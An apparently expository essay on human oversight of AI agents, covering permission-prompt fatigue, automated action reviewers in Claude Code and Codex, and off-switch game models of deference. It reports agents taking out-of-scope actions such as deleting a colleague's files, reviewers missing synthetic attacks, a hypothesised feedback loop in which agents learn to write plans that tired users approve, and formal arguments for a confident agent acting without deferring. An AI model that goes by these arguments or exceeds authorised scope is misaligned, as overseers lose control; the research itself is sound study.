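The evidence that agents' drafts pull people's preferences towards them is mostly indirect. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, discusses the related problem of automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on automated output and fail to notice what the AI missed. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found signs that a model can gain trust by refining its plan, even when its planning has not improved. Both papers suggest that a polished draft could discourage people from questioning its premise, but neither measures how far it shifts their preferences.

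Asking first would not remove the problem, because a question can steer people too. "Delete or archive?" leaves out the possibility that the employee wanted only closed accounts cleared. How an agent presents its suggestions may also matter. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared AI comments attached to specific passages of a text with the same kind of help in a chat window. Writers who got the attached comments made more selective changes and felt more in control, and their revisions were of similar quality. By analogy, the storage agent could put its reason beside each folder, so that the employee can reject one suggestion without reconsidering the rest.

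Anchoring should matter most when the person has not yet decided what she wants and no fact can settle it, as with the tone of a speech. In that case, the agent could ask an open question before showing her anything, or offer two very different drafts. Anchoring should matter less when she knows exactly what she needs. An employee who knows the accounts team needs the 2023 invoices will look for them in the list, whatever the agent has written beside them.

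## Why people stop reading permission prompts

An employee is less likely to read two hundred permission prompts that look alike than one list of two hundred folders, because she can answer each prompt in half a second by clicking where she clicked last time. The prompts protect the firm only if she notices the one that is different.

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. Hospital researchers use the term "alert fatigue" for doctors' tendency to stop heeding warnings from prescribing software. The term covers both habituation and overload, when a doctor has too many alerts and too little time to pick out the important ones.

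A person who understands that an agent's requests are almost always safe can reasonably approve almost all of them and spend little time on each. Akhawe and Felt make a similar point about browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Someone who clicks through a warning may not have read or understood it, or may have judged it a false alarm.

An approval rate cannot show whether a user reads permission prompts. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous requests approves 99.9% of them all, while a user who reads nothing approves 100%. To tell these users apart, a researcher has to see how each responds to a request known to be dangerous.

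### Browser warnings

Early laboratory studies suggested that most people ignored security warnings. Akhawe and Felt checked this against 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to ordinary users in May and June 2013. Users clicked through the following shares:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Insecure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

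Users heeded most warnings of every kind except the insecure-connection warning, which a browser shows when it can't verify a website's identity. Someone may be intercepting the traffic, but often the site's owner has just set something up badly. Malware and phishing warnings were almost never wrong, and people clicked through those least. This pattern could reflect good judgement as much as habituation.

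The speed of the clicks is better evidence of habituation. In Chrome, the most common connection error accounted for 56% of these warnings. People clicked through 82% of the warnings for that error, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired security certificates accounted for 18% of the warnings. People clicked through 57% of those, with about half of the clicks coming within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this pattern as warning fatigue, though they also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work.

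Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember* (2016), tested whether users would heed warnings more often if fewer were repeated. They varied how long Chrome remembered a user's decision to ignore a warning about a site, and recorded responses to 1.6 million warnings. Users heeded 56% of warnings when Chrome forgot the decision at the end of each browsing session, and 75% when it remembered for three months.

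Part of that rise comes from counting fewer repeat warnings. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite its warning. If the browser warns her every time, she ignores nine warnings out of ten. If it remembers her decision, she ignores one out of two, although she has visited the same sites. The experiment shows that many repeat warnings achieved nothing, but it doesn't show that people paid more attention to the remaining ones.

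Keeping users' decisions for longer also appeared to increase regret. Weinberger and Felt treated it as a sign of regret when users who had once ignored a warning heeded it when it reappeared. The rate rose from 16% when Chrome cleared decisions after each session to 26% when it kept them for three months. Chrome adopted a one-week limit, at which users heeded 70% of warnings and the regret rate was 21%. A "don't ask again" button on an agent's permission prompt involves the same trade-off, because it reduces the number of prompts but also prolongs any mistaken approval.

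Redesigning a warning can have a larger effect than rewording it. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a new design for Chrome's connection warning that made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the way to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". In a field experiment, users heeded 58% of the new warnings and 31% of the old ones. After Chrome released the design to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty was not the main reason for the increase. New wording in the old layout added only about one percentage point.

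The new warning did not make people much better informed. When Felt and colleagues showed people its text and asked which of two things might happen if they ignored it, 49% chose correctly, about what guessing would produce. People did worse with the other browsers' texts. The design worked by steering people towards the safe choice. That suits a browser, because turning back from a website is usually acceptable. It would suit an agent's permission prompts less well, because the user wants most of the actions to go ahead and steering her towards refusal would block useful work.

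People also ignore warnings for reasons other than habituation. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just as they encountered a real warning. They had many reasons for heeding or ignoring it, which varied with the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. But most Chrome users saw at most one connection warning a month, according to Felt and colleagues, while someone working with an agent may see fifty prompts in an afternoon.

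### Repeated warnings in the brain and on the phone

Brain scans suggest that people start to habituate to warnings almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. It fell further with each repetition, but less so when the warning's appearance changed.

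In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied 15 people over a working week. Each day, the participants spent half an hour in a scanner and saw the same warnings four times, mixed with other images, while a camera tracked their eyes. Their attention fell during each session and recovered only partly overnight. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth.

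People recognise familiar things faster, so they can look at a warning for less time without making a worse decision. Vance and colleagues therefore also ran a field experiment. They built an app store and had 102 students install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. The students first learned never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and passed a quiz on the rule. Each then saw fewer than five permission warnings a day.

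At the start, the students rejected 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. Three weeks later, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw the design keep changing rejected 76%.

Everyone in this experiment knew which requests to refuse, so ignorance can't explain the decline. Some students may have become bored, or noticed that the apps never did any harm. But both groups did the same task with the same apps, so the 21-point gap between them probably reflects how much attention the warnings attracted.

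### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Doctors override drug alerts at rates that look alarming. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46% and 96%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software in two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95% of the alerts across inpatients and outpatients.

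Many of these overrides were correct. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinical experts judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate, for instance because the patient had already tolerated the drug. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts emergency doctors often overrode, and found only 7.3% clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed them all unread would have been right more than nine times out of ten.

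Wrongly overriding a warning can do serious harm. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 primary-care clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68% of them appropriate. The inappropriate ones put patients at greater risk of problems such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate overload from habituation. They analysed more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, that 112 clinicians received over three and a half years. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier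 one about the same patient.

If habituation were the cause, clinicians would also respond well to a new reminder at first and then gradually stop. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no such decline, but they cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker's own results point more towards overload than habituation, although the clinicians in the study also differed in other ways.

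The right fix depends on why people ignore prompts. Varying the prompts' appearance should help if people ignore them because they all look the same, as it did in the app store, but if too many are useless, the developer has to remove some. Timing also plays a part. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. One clinician reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them.

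### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Careful users could produce either rate, since most of the commands are routine.

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The gap suggests that users pay less attention to prompts, but plans also give them more to disagree with. A user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach, but she has little reason to object to running a test.

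Anthropic also measured attention more directly in an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action, blocked it in 937 cases (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The automated check's block rate did not change with session length.

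The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation. But if the vendor did not choose the moment at random, some of the fall may reflect which testers got through fifty prompts, since people who click quickly see more prompts.

Even early in a session, about 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command, which habituation over fifty prompts can't explain. Some may already have been used to approving prompts in their ordinary work, and others may not have recognised the danger in a line of code. By contrast, the app-store students, who had a short, plainly worded list of what to refuse, rejected 87% of forbidden requests at the start. How easily people can judge a request may therefore matter more than how many they have already seen.

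The testers were probably less careful because they were working in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual.

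Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. An independent experiment with developers working on their own projects would be more convincing. But even if half of the testers who approved the dangerous command would have refused it on their own computers, people would have caught only 57% of these commands, compared with 89% for the automated check.

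Besides approving prompts without reading them, people turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had rules for languages such as Python that amount to nearly the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off altogether. Users who switch off every prompt to avoid the needless ones can lose useful ones too.

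### The cost to later prompts

A developer who prices a permission prompt by the time it takes will count only a few seconds of someone's attention. But if each prompt also makes the person less likely to catch a dangerous action later, the price should include that loss:

cost of a prompt = time taken + (fall in detection × chance of a later dangerous action × harm it would do)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous action has a 2% chance of occurring later in the session and would cost the firm $5,000 if it went undetected. In Anthropic's experiment, detection fell by about 12 percentage points over fifty prompts, or 0.24 points per prompt. If the prompts caused that fall and it was steady, each one costs 0.0024 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $0.24 in lost protection. If answering a prompt takes five seconds of a developer's time, at $60 an hour, that time costs about 8 cents, a third as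 much.

The idea is much older than AI agents. Weinberger and Felt quote Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote in 1984 that "each false alarm reduces the credibility of a warning system". The harm is easy to overlook because it occurs at a later prompt than the one that causes it. A developer who adds a prompt for renaming files seems careful, and when a user approves a deletion an hour later without reading the prompt, nobody connects the two.

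Some of the loss of attention is temporary. In the scanner study, attention partly recovered overnight, and students in the app-store study were more likely to reject a forbidden request after a day or more without a warning. So a prompt probably reduces attention most for later prompts in the same session, which is when a busy agent sends most of them.

### Prompting on ten actions instead of a hundred

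Suppose an agent takes a hundred actions, one of which is dangerous. If it asks permission for all of them, the person reviewing the prompts catches the dangerous one 5% of the time. Now suppose the agent asks only about the ten actions that seem riskiest, and that these include the dangerous one 90% of the time. With so few prompts, the person stays as alert as the testers were early in their sessions and catches 17% of the dangerous actions she sees. She then stops the dangerous action 0.9 × 0.17 = 15.3% of the time, which is about three times as often as before, with a tenth as many prompts.

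It may be unfair to assume 5% detection for all hundred prompts, since the person would still be fairly fresh for the first fifty. If she catches 17% in the first half and 5% in the second, and the dangerous action is equally likely to come at any point, she stops it 11% of the time:

| What the agent asks about | Chance that the person sees the dangerous action | Chance that she catches it if she sees it | Chance that she stops it |
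|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions, low attention throughout | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| All 100 actions, attention falling halfway | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| The riskiest ten | 90% | 17% | 15.3% |
| Ten at random | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |

Choosing ten actions at random is worse than asking about everything, so the benefit depends on how well the agent ranks its actions. To do better than 5%, the ten it chooses must include the dangerous action at least 30% of the time, and to do better than 11%, at least 65%. An agent that has misunderstood an action may also misjudge its risk. A ranking based on whether someone can undo the action, like the five classes that Waghmare and Sufi propose, would depend less on the agent's own confidence.

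Even with the better policy, the dangerous action goes ahead about 85% of the time. The person never sees it in 10% of cases, and sees and approves it in nearly 75%. The developer therefore has more to gain from making the ten prompts easier to judge than from improving the ranking. If the person caught 55% of the dangerous actions she saw, the same rate as the app-store students after three weeks of identical warnings, the ten prompts would stop the dangerous action about half the time.

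An extra "are you sure?" might not make people read more carefully. In Firefox, about 85% of the people who had already clicked twice to get past a connection warning also clicked the third time. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning and then click as often as they need to. Putting details behind a link would probably not help either, since Chrome users opened the explanation for only 1.6% of connection warnings. If a storage agent is about to permanently delete fourteen folders that have no backup, it should say so plainly in the prompt itself.

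## Replacing the human approver with an automated reviewer

If people miss most of the dangerous requests, a developer can have another AI model review the requests instead. Anthropic and OpenAI released such reviewers in 2026, partly because so many users had already found ways to avoid being asked for approval.

The simplest way to avoid approval prompts is to switch them off, which Claude Code calls bypassing permissions and Codex calls Full Access. Another way is to write an allow-rule, which lets certain commands run without a prompt. An allow-rule can be broader than it looks. One that allows any Python program permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points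 every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". An automated reviewer therefore has to be compared with what users really do, which is often to run the agent with no review.

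### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order in which auto mode handles a proposed action:

1. The software applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, a narrow allow-rule lets it run, and an ask rule for a particular command brings up a permission prompt. Auto mode ignores the very broad allow-rules.
2. Reading files and editing them in the working folder usually go ahead without review. Protected locations, such as the agent's own settings, are an exception.
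3. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks each action.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second stage reasons about the same material and can reverse the decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' output. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not use them to win approval, and the output because it might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier's input may not show whose files a command will affect.

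Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes hard denials from soft ones. A hard denial, such as the built-in rule against leaking data, applies whatever the user says. A soft denial covers destructive actions that the user can authorise by asking for them specifically. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

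After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If nobody is there to answer, the agent skips the blocked action and continues the rest of the task.

"Clear out the old customer files" is a general request, and the default rules block agents from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session began. The classifier should therefore stop a storage agent that tries to delete the files permanently, and the agent might archive them instead.

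### Codex's sandbox and reviewer

Codex relies first on a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs approval to do more, such as use the network. With auto-review on, its request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

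The Codex reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It reads command output and some of the agent's messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up. After a denial, the agent must find a materially safer method or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may still deny it.

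Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. The reviewer approves 713 and denies seven. After four of the denials the agent finds a safer alternative, and after the other three it stops to ask the user. Interruptions fall from 720 to three, although OpenAI notes that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox settings.

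Neither the reviewer nor the user checks the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. That is reasonable if the sandbox contains nothing the user would mind losing. But if the old customer files are in the folder the agent is allowed to edit, the agent might delete them without the reviewer checking.

### Needless blocks and missed dangers

Both companies measured how often their reviewers blocked harmless actions and how often they allowed dangerous ones. Researchers created some of the dangerous cases for the test.

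| Company | What the reviewer judged | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Needless block | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed danger | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed danger | 5.7% |
| OpenAI | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Block | 0.9% |
| OpenAI | Synthetic actions by an overeager agent | Missed danger | 9.7% |
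| OpenAI | Synthetic attacks using planted instructions | Missed danger | 0.7% |

The 17% comes from only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% covers three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included other kinds, such as destructive deletions, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, though they considered most of the extra misses minor.

OpenAI's low block rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. The company compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, so the rate measures how often the reviewer disagreed with users. If users approved requests by reflex, some of the reviewer's blocks may have been right and some of its approvals wrong.

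If ten of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, then at Anthropic's measured rates the classifier would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about forty harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. If every block stopped the work until a person answered, users would soon turn the classifier off. But the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so most mistaken blocks only make it retry.

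Synthetic tests are useful because researchers know which actions are dangerous, so they can count the misses and rerun the same cases on an improved reviewer. The safety company Apollo Research did this for Anthropic, whose classifier missed 12% of Apollo's synthetic attacks at first and 7% after changes. But a synthetic test can't show how often such actions occur in ordinary work, or whether real mistakes resemble the invented ones.

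Testing a whole product may also reveal little about its reviewer. Anthropic commissioned 720 simulated attacks on each of several models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the models themselves were already resisting almost all of them. A reviewer's effect was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where auto-review reduced the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

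### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only data that users had agreed to share. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. A score of 7 might mean deleting rows from a live database. The rate was also lower for auto mode at every other severity level.

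This comparison is observational because Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random. Its documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, so manual sessions may have involved more live databases that the agent could damage. The bias could also go in the opposite direction, because auto mode lets sessions run longer and so gives the agent more chances to do harm.

Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, including ten seriously harmful ones that Anthropic flagged. If Anthropic also flagged 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto mode sessions, perhaps because the auto mode sessions included attempts the classifier had blocked, the shares would be 10/159 = 6.3% and 10/417 = 2.4%. The two modes would look very different despite being equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would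 need to publish the rate of harm across all sessions, and preferably assign modes at random.

The people using auto mode have changed since then. It began in March 2026 as an optional preview on the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending that default to most Claude apps. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted sessions and those set up for health data under the US privacy law HIPAA still start in manual mode. A new comparison would have a different selection problem, because users who have never thought about permissions now get auto mode, while those in manual mode have often chosen it.

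### Danger, preference and authority

Reviewers can probably get better at judging danger. Most of them judge the text of a command, but the same clean-up command may remove temporary files in one project and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reviewer called Caper that first runs each command in a sandboxed copy of the workspace with no network connection. It then compares the resulting changes with the user's request and keeps or reverses them. On one set of development tasks, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six existing systems. On a second set, where a command's text did not reveal the harm, Caper's rate was 7.8% and the best of the other systems had a rate of 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1% of harmless versions of those tasks.

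A reviewer that sees what a command does still may not know whether the user had the right to order it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and another agent, Qwen Code, on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. An answer key specified what the agent was allowed to touch. In one task, a user asked the agent to remove old experiment files, and it was allowed to delete only her own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Across all tasks, the reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

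Those rates are poor partly because the reviewers often had no way to tell that an action was out of scope. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had found. Switching to stronger models did not reliably help. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the reviewers approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions, down from 67% to 92%. Needless blocks also became rarer.

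Stating the rules helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules provided, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. A clarifying question at the start might prevent more mistakes than a reviewer at the end, if the user answers it fully. However, the researchers chose deliberately ambiguous tasks, and they took complete rules from the answer key, whereas a real user might forget to mention her colleague's files.

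Even with the rules stated, the Codex reviewer sometimes treated low risk as a substitute for permission. It rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run, it rated 76 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. A user has no right to delete a colleague's files just because someone could restore them, so these approvals make sense only if the reviewer's sole purpose is to prevent damage.

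An automated reviewer can recognise authority that somebody has already granted, for example in a specific instruction or a company policy, but it can't grant authority itself. It may also treat an action as authorised when it isn't. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorised the action.

Preferences raise the same problem. If the storage agent doesn't know whether the employee wants the files deleted or archived, a second model can only guess too. If the second model blocks the deletion, it protects the files, but the agent may then archive them and report success without asking the employee what she wanted.

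A permission prompt sometimes works as an accidental clarifying question. An employee who sees "permanently delete 200 folders" may realise that she meant "archive". Auto mode removes that chance, and according to Anthropic's documentation it also encourages Claude not to stop for clarifying questions unless the user's prompt relies on them. A product that replaces approvals can therefore suppress questions that only the user can answer.

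Users can keep some decisions for themselves by writing an ask rule, which brings up a prompt for their approval of a chosen command even in auto mode. They can also tell the agent something like "don't deploy until I've reviewed it", and the classifier will enforce the instruction. But the software shortens long conversations to save space, and if it drops that message, the classifier will no longer enforce the restriction, so an ask rule is safer for anything important.

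### Out of practice and out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent design damages the human abilities that oversight depends on. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking a fast, dense stream of plans and commands. They get tired and start to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. As they do less of the underlying work, they also lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation they need to catch mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over.

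The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve. The paper doesn't show this happening. It is also uncertain how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills, because much of the evidence for skill loss comes from older forms of automation and from tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot.

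One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. Another objection is that clearer explanations will solve the problem, but a tired user may not read them, and a wrong explanation can mislead them.

The paper's proposed remedies include asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and having people regularly do the work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, though the paper acknowledges that this is a form of workplace surveillance. It also accepts automated checks for matters that don't require judgement, so its objection is mainly to designs that leave the person passive, rather than to automated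 reviewers themselves.

The developers start from the same approval fatigue but draw a different conclusion. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant approval requests make users less safe by leading them to choose Full Access or write overly broad rules. Many of the requests concern mundane network calls that need no human judgement. Neither company presents its reviewer as sufficient. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and OpenAI warns that its reviewer does not guarantee security and is not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

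The developers have the better argument about routine prompts, since approving a three-hundredth harmless network call teaches a user nothing about her project. Their argument about lost skill is weaker. In OpenAI's illustration, the user decides only the three cases out of 10,000 in which the agent found no safe alternative, and she may have watched none of the others. She isn't tired from earlier prompts, but she has little idea of what led to these three. Neither company's post reports how well users judge the few requests that still reach them. One way to find out would be to plant known-dangerous requests among them, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for oversight in general.

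## Deference when the agent is confident

As agents get better at predicting what their principals want, they will have less to ask about. If doubt is the only good reason to check in, a very capable agent should hardly ever do it. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in an extreme case, where the person may respond by switching the agent off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that works for a person's benefit without knowing exactly what she values. The agent is considering one action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the agent off. The agent's payoff is the outcome's value to her, and switching off is worth zero.

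Suppose an action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the user always knows which case she is in, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent should therefore defer even though it is 80% sure that the action is good.

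Now suppose she makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below about 43%, so the agent should defer even to someone who is only slightly better than a coin toss. If the chance of harm is only 1%, however, acting is worth 9.6 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.2*e*. Deferring now pays only if she errs less than about 3% of the time. The limit keeps falling as the agent becomes more confident:

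| Chance of harm | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 10% | 6 | 9 | 25% |
| 5% | 8 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 9.96 | 9.99 | 0.3% |

An agent in the last row would overrule a person who is right 99% of the time. The limits are even lower if asking takes up any of her attention. At a 1% chance of harm, asking even a perfect judge adds only 0.3, so a question is not worth asking if the burden on her is greater than that.

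Higher stakes raise the limit again. If the bad outcome is worth −300 instead of −30, an agent that gives that outcome a 1% chance should defer to anyone who errs less than 23% of the time. So even a confident agent may have good reason to ask before a high-stakes action, provided it recognizes how high the stakes are.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem about free information. But if the agent is certain of the action's value, deferring is no better than acting on its own, even if the person never errs, and any chance that the person decides wrongly makes deferring worse.

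They also work out the incentive when the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

incentive to defer = σ² × s − |μ| × P(override)

Here *s* measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value to her rises, and P(override) is the probability that she reverses what the agent would have done on its own. If her decisions were random, *s* would be zero and the agent could only lose by waiting. Her judgement makes the first term positive, but that term shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more certain.

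The paper's example of justified disobedience is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler has poor judgement, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

In the paper's simulations, keeping an agent artificially unsure of what a person wanted strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, because it also didn't know what to propose. This loss of usefulness was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. Agents did best when their uncertainty matched the evidence, so a well-informed agent should be confident.

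### How deference fails

An agent may also be confident without being well informed. Suppose the true chance of harm is 20%, but the agent puts it at 1% and expects the person to err 5% of the time. It values acting at 9.6 and deferring at 9.39, so it acts, although acting is actually worth 2 and deferring 7.3. This kind of mistake is a realistic worry given how overconfident Kaddour and colleagues found agents to be.

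A confident agent can do better by acting without asking, even when the person's answers are rarely wrong. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so it is 90% sure that she would want it. If Alice's reply misrepresents her wishes more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. This threshold is so low because an unwanted booking would do little harm, while wrongly passing up the hotel would lose a lot of value. Alice might misspeak, lie or deceive herself, and an assistant with a realistic view of people would have to allow for all three.

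Neth also separates deferring from learning, since an agent can be willing to ask a question and still ignore the answer. Good's theorem covers an agent that hears an answer and then does what seems best, whereas an agent that defers has to do what the person decides. If Alice's replies are wrong 2% of the time, Rob will book the hotel whatever she says, so it loses nothing by listening to her reply but does lose by being bound by it.

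Sometimes the agent knows something the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which someone wants to delete files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version its deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
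|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the agent always asks "shall I run the code?" without saying which code it has, she should agree only if her computer runs 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The agent can raise the average to 1.75 by running version 1.0 code without asking and asking only about version 2.0 code. So it can be right not to defer even to a perfectly rational person. But if the agent can tell her which code it has when it asks, she can avoid both bad combinations, which raises the average to 2 and removes the agent's reason to act without asking. Garber and colleagues warn, however, that partial improvements in communication can lead an agent to defer less.

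### Should robots be obedient?

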